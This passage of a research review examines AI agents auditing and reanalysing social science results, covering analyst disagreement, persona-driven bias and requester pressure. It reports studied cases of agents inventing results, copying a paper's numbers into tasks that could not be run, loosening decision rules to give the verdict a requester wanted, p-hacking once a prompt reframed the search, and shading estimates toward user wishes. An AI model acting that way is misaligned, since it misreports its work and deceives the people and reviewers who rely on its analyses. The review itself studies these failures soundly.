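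To find out whether an error matters, an auditor must correct it and rerun the analysis. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.18, and an agent finds that the code failed to exclude some respondents. If the corrected estimate is 0.17 with nearly the same standard error, the paper needs a correction but its conclusion stands. If the estimate falls to 0.02, the conclusion probably doesn't hold. Once the code runs, an agent can often produce the corrected estimate in minutes, so an audit that only lists errors leaves out the most useful step.

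Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether results depend on very small parts of the data. In 963 of 1,908 economics articles, about half, removing a single unit changed a reported point estimate by more than 100%. A change that large either turns a positive estimate negative or more than doubles it.

But the count includes an article if even one of its reported estimates changes this much, which can easily happen when an estimate is close to zero. For example, 100 observations with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1 give a standard error of 0.1. Removing one observation with a value of 2.5 lowers the average to about −0.005, a change of 125%. The sign of the original estimate was already unreliable because the estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

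For a simple average, removing one observation cannot shift the estimate by more than its usual standard error. A change above 100% is therefore possible only when the estimate is less than one standard error from zero, far short of statistical significance. Regression coefficients have no such limit, because one observation with an extreme value of an explanatory variable can largely determine the slope. The worrying cases among the 963 are those where the fragile estimate is statistically significant and central to the article's argument. An auditor should count those separately, then find out whether the influential unit is a data-entry error or a real place or person that the theory ought to explain.

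## How analytical choices and prior beliefs change the answer

Two error-free analyses can give opposite answers. Someone studying whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state must decide which countries to include, which survey questions measure support, and whether to count the immigrants already living in a country or only the new arrivals. Careful researchers choose differently, and often there is no single best option. An auditor testing a published result must make similar choices, so its verdict depends partly on its own habits and beliefs.

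### Seventy-three teams, one dataset

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration of this problem in social science. In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams analyzed the same cross-country survey data and reached opposite results on whether immigration reduces support for social policy.

Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's workflow. Those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. This is puzzling because the teams used the same data to answer the same question, so almost nothing except their choices could have made the results differ. Perhaps the choices matter mainly in combination, or the important ones were too small for anyone to record.

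A single reanalysis that contradicts a published result may therefore differ from it no more than two competent teams would differ from each other.

### Researchers' politics as an explanation

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined whether the researchers' views on immigration helped explain their results. The project had asked 158 of the researchers, in 71 teams, for their position on immigration policy before they analyzed the data. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social programs, and teams that opposed it tended to report more negative ones. An earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reports that other participants gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

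The teams seem to have differed in a few specific choices. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, anti-immigration teams tended to measure the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), use fewer countries and analyze one survey question at a time. Pro-immigration teams more often measured the flow of new arrivals and used more countries or a scale that combined several questions.

But the link between politics and results is now also contested. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reran the analysis and got the published numbers, so an auditor who stopped there would have approved the result. They also found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically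 significant.

The correction doesn't prove that politics had no influence, since a modest effect could easily go undetected among 71 teams. Other figures from the project suggest that any effect was modest. Alizadeh and colleagues sorted the teams into thirds by their views on immigration policy. On average, 28% of an anti-immigration team's estimates were significantly negative, compared with 25% for teams in the middle third. In each of those two groups, only two of the 24 teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

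### Agents disagree without any push

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested whether agents that run the same model, and so share their training and instructions, reach the same answers. In this 150-agent experiment, mentioned earlier, they gave the agents ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, and asked whether six features of the market had changed. One hundred agents ran Sonnet 4.6 and 50 ran Opus 4.6. Each worked in a sealed container because agents in a trial run had been able to see one another's work.

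How much the agents disagreed depended heavily on how precisely the instructions defined the question. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed, with the middle half of their estimates between 6.2% and 6.6% a year. But the instructions didn't define "daily trading volume". Ninety agents counted the dollars traded and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted the shares traded and found a decline of about 5% a year. Agents within each group agreed almost exactly, and the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates.

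Both groups were right. SPY's price rose steeply over the decade, so the dollar value traded could grow while the number of shares traded fell. An auditor could "refute" a paper's claim about volume with an accurate calculation of a different quantity, so an audit should specify the exact quantity before the agent starts.

Gao and Xiao also found that each model had stable habits. Opus agents measured volume in dollars 80% of the time and Sonnet agents 50% of the time, so the choice of model changed how likely an auditor was to conclude that volume had risen. The models differed more on market efficiency, which concerns whether past prices help predict future ones. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals, while 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change predicts the next. When fifty Opus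 agents all choose the same measure, their agreement reflects a shared habit and is weak evidence that another analyst would get the same answer.

The agents may also have tried too few methods. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of teams in the human finance project that inspired the experiment calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao suspect that they contributed to this by asking for an average yearly change and giving an example. The human project also used different data and mostly different hypotheses, but the disagreement among agents could still easily understate the disagreement among experts.

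### Agreement by imitation

After the first round, two AI reviewers sent each agent written criticism of its report. Many agents made substantial revisions, and 42% changed the name of a measure. But their estimates moved away from the middle of the group about as often as toward it, and the spread of results hardly changed.

Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports had a much larger effect. Four of the five measured price impact (how far trading moves the price) trade by trade. The share of agents using that method rose from 56% to 99%, and the spread of estimates fell by 80%. The top reports were split on whether to measure volume in dollars or shares. Of the 90 agents that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars.

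The agents had no new information about which measure suited the question, so Gao and Xiao call this imitation and stress that the final estimates are no more correct than the first. Auditors should therefore put little weight on agreement among agents that have read one another's reports. An agent that has read the disputed paper may imitate its methods in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

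### Fixing the quantity in advance

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed the kind of ambiguity that split the volume estimates. They used three datasets. The first, on whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, had already divided human researchers, with 20 of 29 teams finding significant evidence of bias. The second came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers. The third contained decades of US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology.

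Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen3 models. In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or recalled the published soccer finding instead of analyzing the data. So an AI auditor read all 4,946 transcripts in full, and it approved 3,303 of the analyses.

The approved runs still disagreed. For television news, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, which regression they chose, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined election years. Defining the quantity would have resolved nearly all of the disagreement about SPY's volume, but here it left many other choices open.

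Fixing more of the analysis can narrow the range further. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the details the team had left out made little difference. But this was only one analysis, and the dataset is famous and was probably in the models' training data.

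### Neutral runs on the immigration question

The 20 Codex runs on the immigration question described earlier used GPT-5.5 with no stated political belief. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the same question 20 times. The table compares both agents with 20 randomly chosen human teams, and its last row covers all the human teams with a recorded conclusion.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
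|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| 95% confidence interval includes zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Concluded that the hypothesis was supported | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The percentages weight each team or run equally. Most estimates in all three groups were null, and the agents' conclusions were about as cautious as the human teams'.

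The prompt may have encouraged this caution. The agents learned from it that an earlier study had found no general effect, and their task was to test whether that null result held up. The human participants also knew the earlier result, because they had first replicated that study, so comparing them with the agents is reasonable. But the runs don't show what an agent would conclude without knowing that result.

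The agents also made different choices from the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' models with the 342 human ones and found that no agent model matched any human model on all 174 recorded choices. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Claude Code's main specification usually included the stock and flow of immigrants together, which none of the sampled human teams did. So a finding that holds in every analysis an agent tries may still fail in one a specialist would consider obvious.

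### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Unlike the researchers discussed so far, Miao, Pritchard and Zou told the agents what to believe in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026). They did this for four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare programs, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

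For each question, two groups of 20 agents received opposing personas, each a short description of a scientist with strong views. The agents ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten statistical models and used the results to choose the next ten. After ten rounds, it reported one of its 100 results. The instructions required rigorous data analysis and did not specify which answer to reach.

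On the immigration question, agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report negative effects on support for welfare programs, while agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report positive ones. The average gap was 0.020, which means that when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differ by two percentage points.

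Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions. For social media and gut bacteria, researchers dispute whether an effect exists, so Miao and colleagues compared the size of the estimates and ignored their direction. The believers reported larger effects than the skeptics, which is a milder disagreement than finding effects in opposite directions.

They also reran the immigration experiment after randomly reassigning the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real connection with people's attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but didn't disappear. The dataset has about 152,000 respondents, but the immigration figures vary only across those 107 or so combinations. With so few, some specifications will show a pattern by chance, and an agent that tries 100 has many chances to find one that supports a particular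 conclusion.

### How the gap opens

Human many-analyst projects usually record only what each team reports. Miao and colleagues logged every model their agents fitted, so they could see when agents with opposing personas diverged. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they searched in different directions. It widened again when the agents chose which results to report, because those results fit their personas better than their average results in round ten did.

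On immigration, the agents differed mainly in their choice of measure. After adjusting for other choices, the odds of a positive result were about one-ninth as high in specifications that used the stock of immigrants as in other specifications, and about five times as high in those that used the flow. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Borjas and Breznau described the same difference among the human teams.

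The logs also record how the agents justified their choices. Two agents with opposing personas got almost the same negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a finding, but the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them. It decided to add country fixed effects, a standard precaution that compares each country with itself over time. Across all the agents' analyses, country fixed effects made a positive result slightly less likely, so they probably didn't produce the pro-immigration result. It may have mattered more that this agent had found a reason to continue the analysis.

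The sign of a result was also easy to predict from the choices behind it. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 specifications from anti-immigration, pro-immigration and neutral agents, and trained a program to predict whether each estimate was positive. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the test specifications could closely resemble ones from the same agent in the training data. Breznau and colleagues could explain very little of the variation among human researchers' results, but they were predicting the size of each result, which is harder than predicting its sign, and Miao's program could also learn from combinations of choices.

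The agents seem to have leaned toward their personas without picking the most extreme result available. The middle 95% of effect estimates in the pool span about 0.040, which would imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.010 if the estimates followed a bell curve. The largest of 100 independent draws from such a curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Two agents with opposing personas that each reported their most favorable result would then differ by about 0.050, or two and a half times the actual gap. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates from one run resemble each other.

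### Comparing the agents with people

Miao and colleagues report that the agents' gap was 72% of the 0.028 gap among human researchers. That percentage is less reliable than it looks. The human results come from the data behind Borjas and Breznau's paper, and Auspurg and Brüderl found the coding error in that data, so the error may also affect the human gap. Miao and colleagues also labeled human teams by how strongly the teams believed the hypothesis, which isn't the same as opposing immigration.

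A few extreme results could also account for much of the human gap. One anti-immigration analysis put the effect at −0.35, meaning a one-point rise in the immigrant share would cut support by 35 percentage points. If that were one team's figure in a group of 21, it would shift the group's average by about 0.017.

In z-scores, however, the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, about nine times the human difference of 0.6, so the agents' opposing results looked far more statistically certain than the human teams' did. The 72% therefore doesn't show that agents with a stated belief are less biased than people.

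### What reviewers could and couldn't see

Reviewers may not catch this. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4, running in Codex, check all 160 reported analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and all the persona gaps above come from analyses that passed. People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that agents had written them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

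Before the review that produced these pass rates, another agent checked each analysis for major errors and repaired its standard errors and significance tests where necessary. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, so they could judge whether its method was defensible, but they couldn't know that the agent had fitted 99 other models and seen their results before choosing this one. The analyses from opposing personas passed at similar rates, as one would expect if the bias lay in the choice among acceptable analyses.

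Individual verdicts were much less reliable than the overall rates suggest. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, using a statistic designed for cases where most items pass. But two reviewers passing analyses at random, one 86% of the time and the other 78%, would also agree on about 70% of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the analyses looked defensible to experts, but little evidence that the AI reviewer could tell which ones did.

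### A stated belief that changed little

Alizadeh and colleagues had published a seemingly opposite result a month earlier. They repeated their immigration runs with one sentence added at the start, casting the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favored tougher immigration laws. For both Claude Code and Codex, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief.

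The verdicts changed only slightly. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four of 20 for Codex, increases that could easily be due to chance. A weak effect remains possible, because with so few runs the experiment could reliably detect only a large change, such as a jump from 10% of runs to about half. One Claude Code run did relax its rule for declaring support and then reached a supportive verdict with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

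Alizadeh and colleagues also report that the belief changed the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code used more countries and Codex added more fixed effects. None of these shifts was statistically detectable on its own, and the two agents' shifts were unrelated, so they may just be ordinary variation between runs.

Bertran and colleagues told some agents to assume that the hypothesis was true and others to suspect that it was false. The two groups differed modestly in how often they supported the hypothesis. Explicitly telling agents to look for support had a much larger effect.

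### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models |
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief against none | Hypothesis described as true or as probably false |
| How the agent got the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder every round | One sentence at the start | A paragraph at the end of the instructions |
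| Planning | Revise after each of ten rounds | Write a plan first, then follow it | Up to the agent |
| Result compared | One, chosen from 100 | Average of all estimates, plus the verdict | One main estimate and a verdict |
| Effect of the belief | Clear gap | No detectable change | Modest difference |

Miao and colleagues tested some possible explanations for the gap. They found a similar gap with GPT-5.4 in Codex, so it isn't peculiar to Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Code. They also found a gap when they required every agent to use the stock of immigrants and the same combined measure of support, so the choice between stocks and flows can't be the whole explanation.

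The logs also show that the gap widened when agents chose one result to report. An average of all estimates, like the one Alizadeh and colleagues used, would not capture this effect. But selection can't fully explain the disagreement between the experiments either, because the gap was already present in the average results of the later rounds, before any agent chose what to report.

The most plausible remaining explanation is planning. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents write a plan before running any analysis, follow it, report failed models and avoid tuning the results. Their setup resembles the first round of the persona experiment, when the agents hadn't yet seen any results and the two sides barely differed. On this reading, the two experiments are consistent, and a stated belief has little effect on an agent's first analyses but more once the agent can react to what it finds.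 Bertran and colleagues' agents were free to react but didn't have to fit 100 models, which might explain the modest difference in that study. No one has tested this explanation directly by running the same agents with and without a binding plan.

The wording of the prompts could matter as well. Besides assigning a belief, Miao and colleagues described the pro-immigration persona as approaching empirical analysis from its political perspective, and they told agents with either persona to trust their own judgment about "which findings are most credible and important". Every round then began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question." An agent could reasonably take all this as permission to favor results that fit its assigned belief. Miao and colleagues didn't report a version without the reminders, so their experiment can't separate the effect of holding a belief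 from the effect of being reminded of it ten times.

Part of the difference may come from what each experiment compared. Agents given opposing beliefs should differ more from each other than agents given one belief differ from agents given none. If neutral agents fell halfway between the two personas, for example, each persona would differ from neutral by 0.010. Being told about the earlier null result could also have held back the agents in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

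Newer models may be less affected by a stated belief, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are more recent than the models that showed the clear gap. But the oldest models, tested by Bertran and colleagues, also responded only modestly, so the results show no simple trend with model age.

An experiment could separate the main explanations by giving agents one of two opposing beliefs, with or without a binding plan and with or without the reminders. Running each of the eight combinations 20 times would cost about $270, at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

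## When the requester wants a particular answer

Whoever orders an audit can push an agent toward a conclusion, even if the agent hasn't been assigned a political belief. The requester can give it the published paper, which shows it what numbers to expect, ask it to confirm the paper, or, most forcefully, tell it which result to produce. An agent may resist one of these pressures but fail under another. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed its answers when researchers asked it to review published claims sympathetically, but it reversed most of its verdicts when another team told it to select supporting results.

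### Showing the agent the published result

Both agents correctly answered "No Data" on SocSci-Repro-Bench's ten impossible tasks when they had only the replication package. Alizadeh and colleagues then reran the whole benchmark with each paper's PDF included. In a further test, they supplied the PDF and a confirmatory prompt that told the agent to explore other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones.

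| What the agent had | Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | Codex, ten impossible tasks | Claude Code, other 211 tasks | Codex, other 211 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package only | 100% | 100% | about 93% | about 60% |
| Package and PDF | 63.3% | 90.0% | about 96% | about 64% |
| Package, PDF and confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% | about 95% | about 75% |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from subtracting the impossible tasks from the overall scores.

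When the agents got an impossible task wrong, they tended to use numbers from the paper in place of results they couldn't compute. An agent that did this in an audit would report that it had successfully reproduced an analysis that nobody could run.

Each percentage for the impossible tasks is based on only 30 answers, from three runs of ten tasks, so a single task that fails in every run lowers the score by ten points. With the PDF, Claude Code got 11 of the 30 wrong and Codex got three wrong. With both the PDF and the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code got nine wrong and Codex got 12 wrong. Claude Code's increase from no wrong answers to 11 is hard to dismiss as chance, but the difference between 11 and nine is too small to be meaningful.

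Claude Code's score fell from 100% to 63.3% when it was given the PDF alone, and was 70.0% when it was also given the confirmatory prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to 70.0% to the prompt, but the prompt did no visible harm beyond that of the PDF. Codex did fairly well with the PDF alone and much worse once the prompt was added. Neutral wording might therefore protect an audit by Codex, but an audit by Claude Code would also need to withhold the paper from the agent.

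The confirmatory prompt also raised Codex's score on the tasks that can be done, from about 64% to 75%. With the PDF alone, Codex had produced no output on 12.2% of all tasks, and the prompt cut this to 0.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the goal made Codex keep working through errors. That may be right, but Codex could also read many of the answers in the PDF, and a copied number counts as correct. Codex gave a false answer in 12 of its 30 attempts at impossible tasks, so it may also have copied some answers when it couldn't get a script to run.

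### Asking for sympathy or skepticism

Holtdirk and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. They repeated their test of published claims from SCORE with two additions to the prompt. In the confirmatory version, they told Opus 4.7 to act as a supportive reviewer who expects the claim to hold up. In the critical version, they told it to act as a skeptical reviewer who doubts that the claim is as robust as the authors say.

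| Framing | Effect within 0.05 of the original d | Same conclusion as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 24% | 80% |
| Confirmatory | 24% | 82% |
| Critical | 28% | 77% |

The skeptical version recovered the published effect only four percentage points more often than the supportive one. The two differed by five points in how often they reached the original conclusion, or about eight of the 169 studies. The comparison covers many real studies, so it is good evidence that mild framing does little harm.

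But the setup gave the framing little opportunity to affect the results. Each run produced only one analysis, so the agent could not choose among several results, and combining five runs would hide an occasional lapse. The agent may also have anchored on the original conclusions even under the neutral prompt.

### The same estimates, the opposite verdict

Opus 4.7 behaved very differently in the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues. They repeated their 20 runs per agent, but told the agents to try alternative defensible analyses and select the results that best fit the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of its 20 runs, up from two.

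Claude Code's estimates moved far less. The hypothesis predicts a negative effect, and the share of significantly negative estimates rose from about 19% to 26%, which could be ordinary variation between runs. Claude Code changed its methods considerably, but this had little effect on the overall spread of results. Ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, fell from 60% of its models to 22%, and it controlled for the type of welfare state much less often.

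The estimates didn't have to change for an agent to report support for the hypothesis, because some supported it even in the neutral runs. Claude Code fitted about 53 models on average in those runs. If 19% of them gave significantly negative estimates, a typical run contained around ten that an agent looking for support could present as the answer.

A decision rule is meant to keep the agent from fitting its verdict to the answer the requester wants. Suppose the plan counts the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. If only two do, the hypothesis is not supported. Without the rule, the agent could correctly report that most effects point in the expected direction and that two are significant, then call this support.

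Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code reached its new verdicts mainly by leaving such rules out. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. But the paper's counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Under the neutral prompt, nine of the 20 plans had no rule, and only two of those nine runs ended in support. At that rate, the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule would have produced fewer than three supporting verdicts. Among runs that did have a rule, at least six of the eight confirmatory runs ended in support, compared with none of the 11 neutral runs.

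The rules became easier to satisfy or ignore. Six neutral plans required a set number of significant outcomes, compared with only two confirmatory plans. Ten neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with only two confirmatory ones. The person ordering the audit should therefore set the rule, rather than rely on the agent to write one, and check that the conclusion follows it.

In three confirmatory runs, the agent relaxed its standards more openly. In one of them, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results, on the grounds that 16 of 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction. The estimates came from the same surveys, so they are not 18 separate pieces of evidence.

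Codex, running GPT-5.5, was more resistant. Its supporting verdicts rose from three of 20 to five of 20, which could easily be chance, and no run relaxed the significance threshold to 0.10. However, five runs counted a significant negative effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants as support, compared with one of the neutral runs. This rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass. If immigration had no effect and the two tests were independent, the chance of a false pass would almost double, from 2.5% to 4.9%.

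The share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive also fell, from 15.8% to 5.0%. Positive estimates contradict the hypothesis, so the share would fall if the instruction had steered Codex's choice of models. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that it didn't. With only 20 runs, the drop may also be noise.

The political scientist Pepinsky (2026) noticed something similar in ordinary use. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, he writes that Claude Code could carry out his tasks but made mistakes when it interpreted the results. In several test cases it misread basic regressions and seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear. He suspects that language models have trouble learning to interpret statistical output, so some of these misreadings may have been plain errors rather than flattery.

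### Asking for a significant result

Some requesters don't mind which result they get, as long as it is statistically significant. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would do this on request, using four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. It used eight prompts, which combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure. It ran 640 sessions across two agents, or ten for each combination of study, prompt and agent.

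*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts. When asked directly for significant results, they refused and called the request scientific misconduct. The strongest prompt got around these refusals by presenting a search through specifications as a way to report uncertainty. The agents then searched systematically and produced inflated estimates.

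The estimates moved further when the study's design left more choices open. A simple randomized experiment may need only a comparison of two averages, so there are few alternative analyses to try. A study of existing records usually offers many possible controls, samples and time periods, and some combination of them may produce a large effect. The contested findings that most need an audit often come from studies of existing records.

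The successful prompt is also hard to guard against because it resembles a robustness check, in which researchers run many specifications and should report the range of estimates. Misconduct begins when someone picks the most favorable estimate and presents it as the main result. An agent that refuses only requests that sound dishonest will miss this.

People make such requests at work without any researcher prompting them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps with A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. The people running the tests wanted positive results, and in several sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing days with unfavorable readings. Some of them asked whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether the agent could find a valid reason to drop a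 particular date, and these requests occasionally worked.

Searching for a favorable week increases the risk of a false result. In a four-week test, if the new version makes no difference and the weeks are independent, the chance that at least one week looks significant is about 19%, instead of the usual 5%. The chance rises further if the seven-day period can start on any day.

Newer models still have this problem. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

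On data with no effects, a single test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent tests and report the best one to reach 54%, and about 41 to reach 88%. The request specified no hypothesis or direction, so asking for something compelling was enough to produce these rates. Asking an auditor for one compelling flaw in a paper might have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test that.

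### When the requester wants the finding to fail

Making a real effect look doubtful can be easier than making a false one look real. In the invented example of an effect of 0.18 with p = 0.03, dropping a quarter of the respondents at random would increase the standard error by about 15%. Even if the estimate stayed at 0.18, p would rise to about 0.06. The auditor could truthfully report that the effect was not significant in the sample they used.

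Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether models would report no effect when a user wanted that answer. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and had no effect in the others, so the true average increase by the end was 4.17%. The increase built up gradually, so a sound analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger gives about 2%.

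Fourteen models analyzed the data under three prompts. One asked for the merger's effect, another said the user wanted to show that prices rose, and the third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Most models completed 30 runs under each prompt, and Google's completed 15.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt tended to shift their estimates the most when the user wanted to find no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reduced theirs sharply. The best models also tended to report larger effects when the user wanted to find a price rise. The overall pattern held when Allen and Peterson relabeled the hospitals as stores and the prices as revenue.

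Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model notices more ways to analyze the data and is also better at guessing what the user wants. In their data, a model could report a small effect without inventing anything by emphasizing the unaffected departments or the early months, before prices had risen much. But newer models also tended to be more accurate, so some other change in how companies train them could explain the pattern. Fourteen models from four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

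The averages also include conclusions of "no effect" as estimates of zero. If a model calculated an increase of 1.8% under both prompts but dismissed it as no effect when the user wanted none, its recorded estimate would fall to zero even though only its interpretation had changed. Some of the reported shift could therefore reflect changes in interpretation like Claude Code's in the immigration study, but toward rejecting an effect.

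Balani and Panda tested openly hostile instructions. They gave a model four written summaries of study statistics, without the data, and asked it to interpret each one under different prompts. One prompt was neutral, and another told the model to be brutally critical and focus only on weaknesses. The summaries described a genuine effect, an apparent effect explained by another factor, a convincing null result, and a null result from a sample too small to settle the question. The researchers ran each combination of prompt and summary 30 times, and a language model judged whether each report reached the correct conclusion.

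When the effect was real, the judge found wrong conclusions in 29 of 30 reports (97%) under the hostile prompt and in none under the neutral one. The model called the result suspect, for instance because of the sample size or because the effects were so similar across tasks, but didn't deny that the effect was there. When another factor explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 reports had a wrong conclusion, whatever the prompt.

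The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because all 30 reports concern the same invented study. It measures how consistently the model reacted to that study, not how often it would misjudge others. The prompt also told the model not to look for positive interpretations, so a one-sided report is unsurprising.

The judge's labels are also inconsistent. The judge labeled 29 of the 30 hostile reports on the genuine effect both as reaching the wrong conclusion and as keeping the correct conclusion but changing the tone. A report can't do both, so someone would need to read the reports to find out how many misjudged the evidence.

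There is still little evidence about hostile requesters. Holtdirk and colleagues used real studies, but in their critical prompt they asked for skepticism without saying they wanted the claim to fail. Allen and Peterson did state such a wish, but they used simulated data and models that newer ones have since replaced. None of these experiments had an agent audit a published study for someone who openly wanted it refuted.

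## Measuring and correcting selective analysis

An analysis that an agent picked from a hundred can look exactly like one planned in advance, with the same data, sensible controls and code that runs. In the persona experiment, most reported analyses passed review even though each agent had fitted 99 other models. Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents speed up the production of plausible, endlessly revisable analyses, from which someone can pick the publishable positive results.

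The p-value doesn't reveal selective analysis because it is calculated as if nobody had looked at the results before choosing the test. Even a mild preference for good results can push the rate of false findings above the usual 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two analyses to choose from and reports the first with a probability of one minus its p-value. The agent almost always reports the first analysis if its p-value is 0.01 and almost never if it is 0.99. If there is no effect, the first analysis has a p-value below 0.05 in 9.75% of the cases in which the agent reports it. This is nearly twice the usual 5%, even though the agent has calculated every p-value correctly.

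Two proposals now exist for measuring selective analysis by agents. One compares a reported result with the results of other analyses of the same data. The other reruns the agent on different data to see whether its choice of analysis changes.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues define the m-value (short for "multiverse value") as the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data gives a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. An analysis counts as plausible if it passes a review for major errors. The m-value describes how a result would vary across analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary across datasets under a single analysis.

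Suppose a paper reports a z-score of −3, and an auditor has 200 reviewed analyses of the same data. If six of them have a z-score of −3 or lower, the share is 6/200, or 0.03. That is the m-value if the direction of the claim was fixed beforehand. Otherwise, Miao and colleagues double the smaller tail, as in an ordinary two-sided test:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share at or below the claim, share at or above it).

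The two-sided m-value in this example is therefore 0.06.

Miao and colleagues collect the comparison analyses with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes personas for both sides of the question, plus a neutral one. Several agents with each persona then analyze the data, and the system logs every model they fit, including those the agents would never have reported. Other agents check and repair each analysis, and a reviewer model discards any that still have major errors. Finally, the researchers find where the reported claim falls among the remaining analyses.

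For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim about that question. The middle 95% of the z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of this one dataset could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. A z-score of −4, with a p-value below 0.0001, would not be unusual among them.

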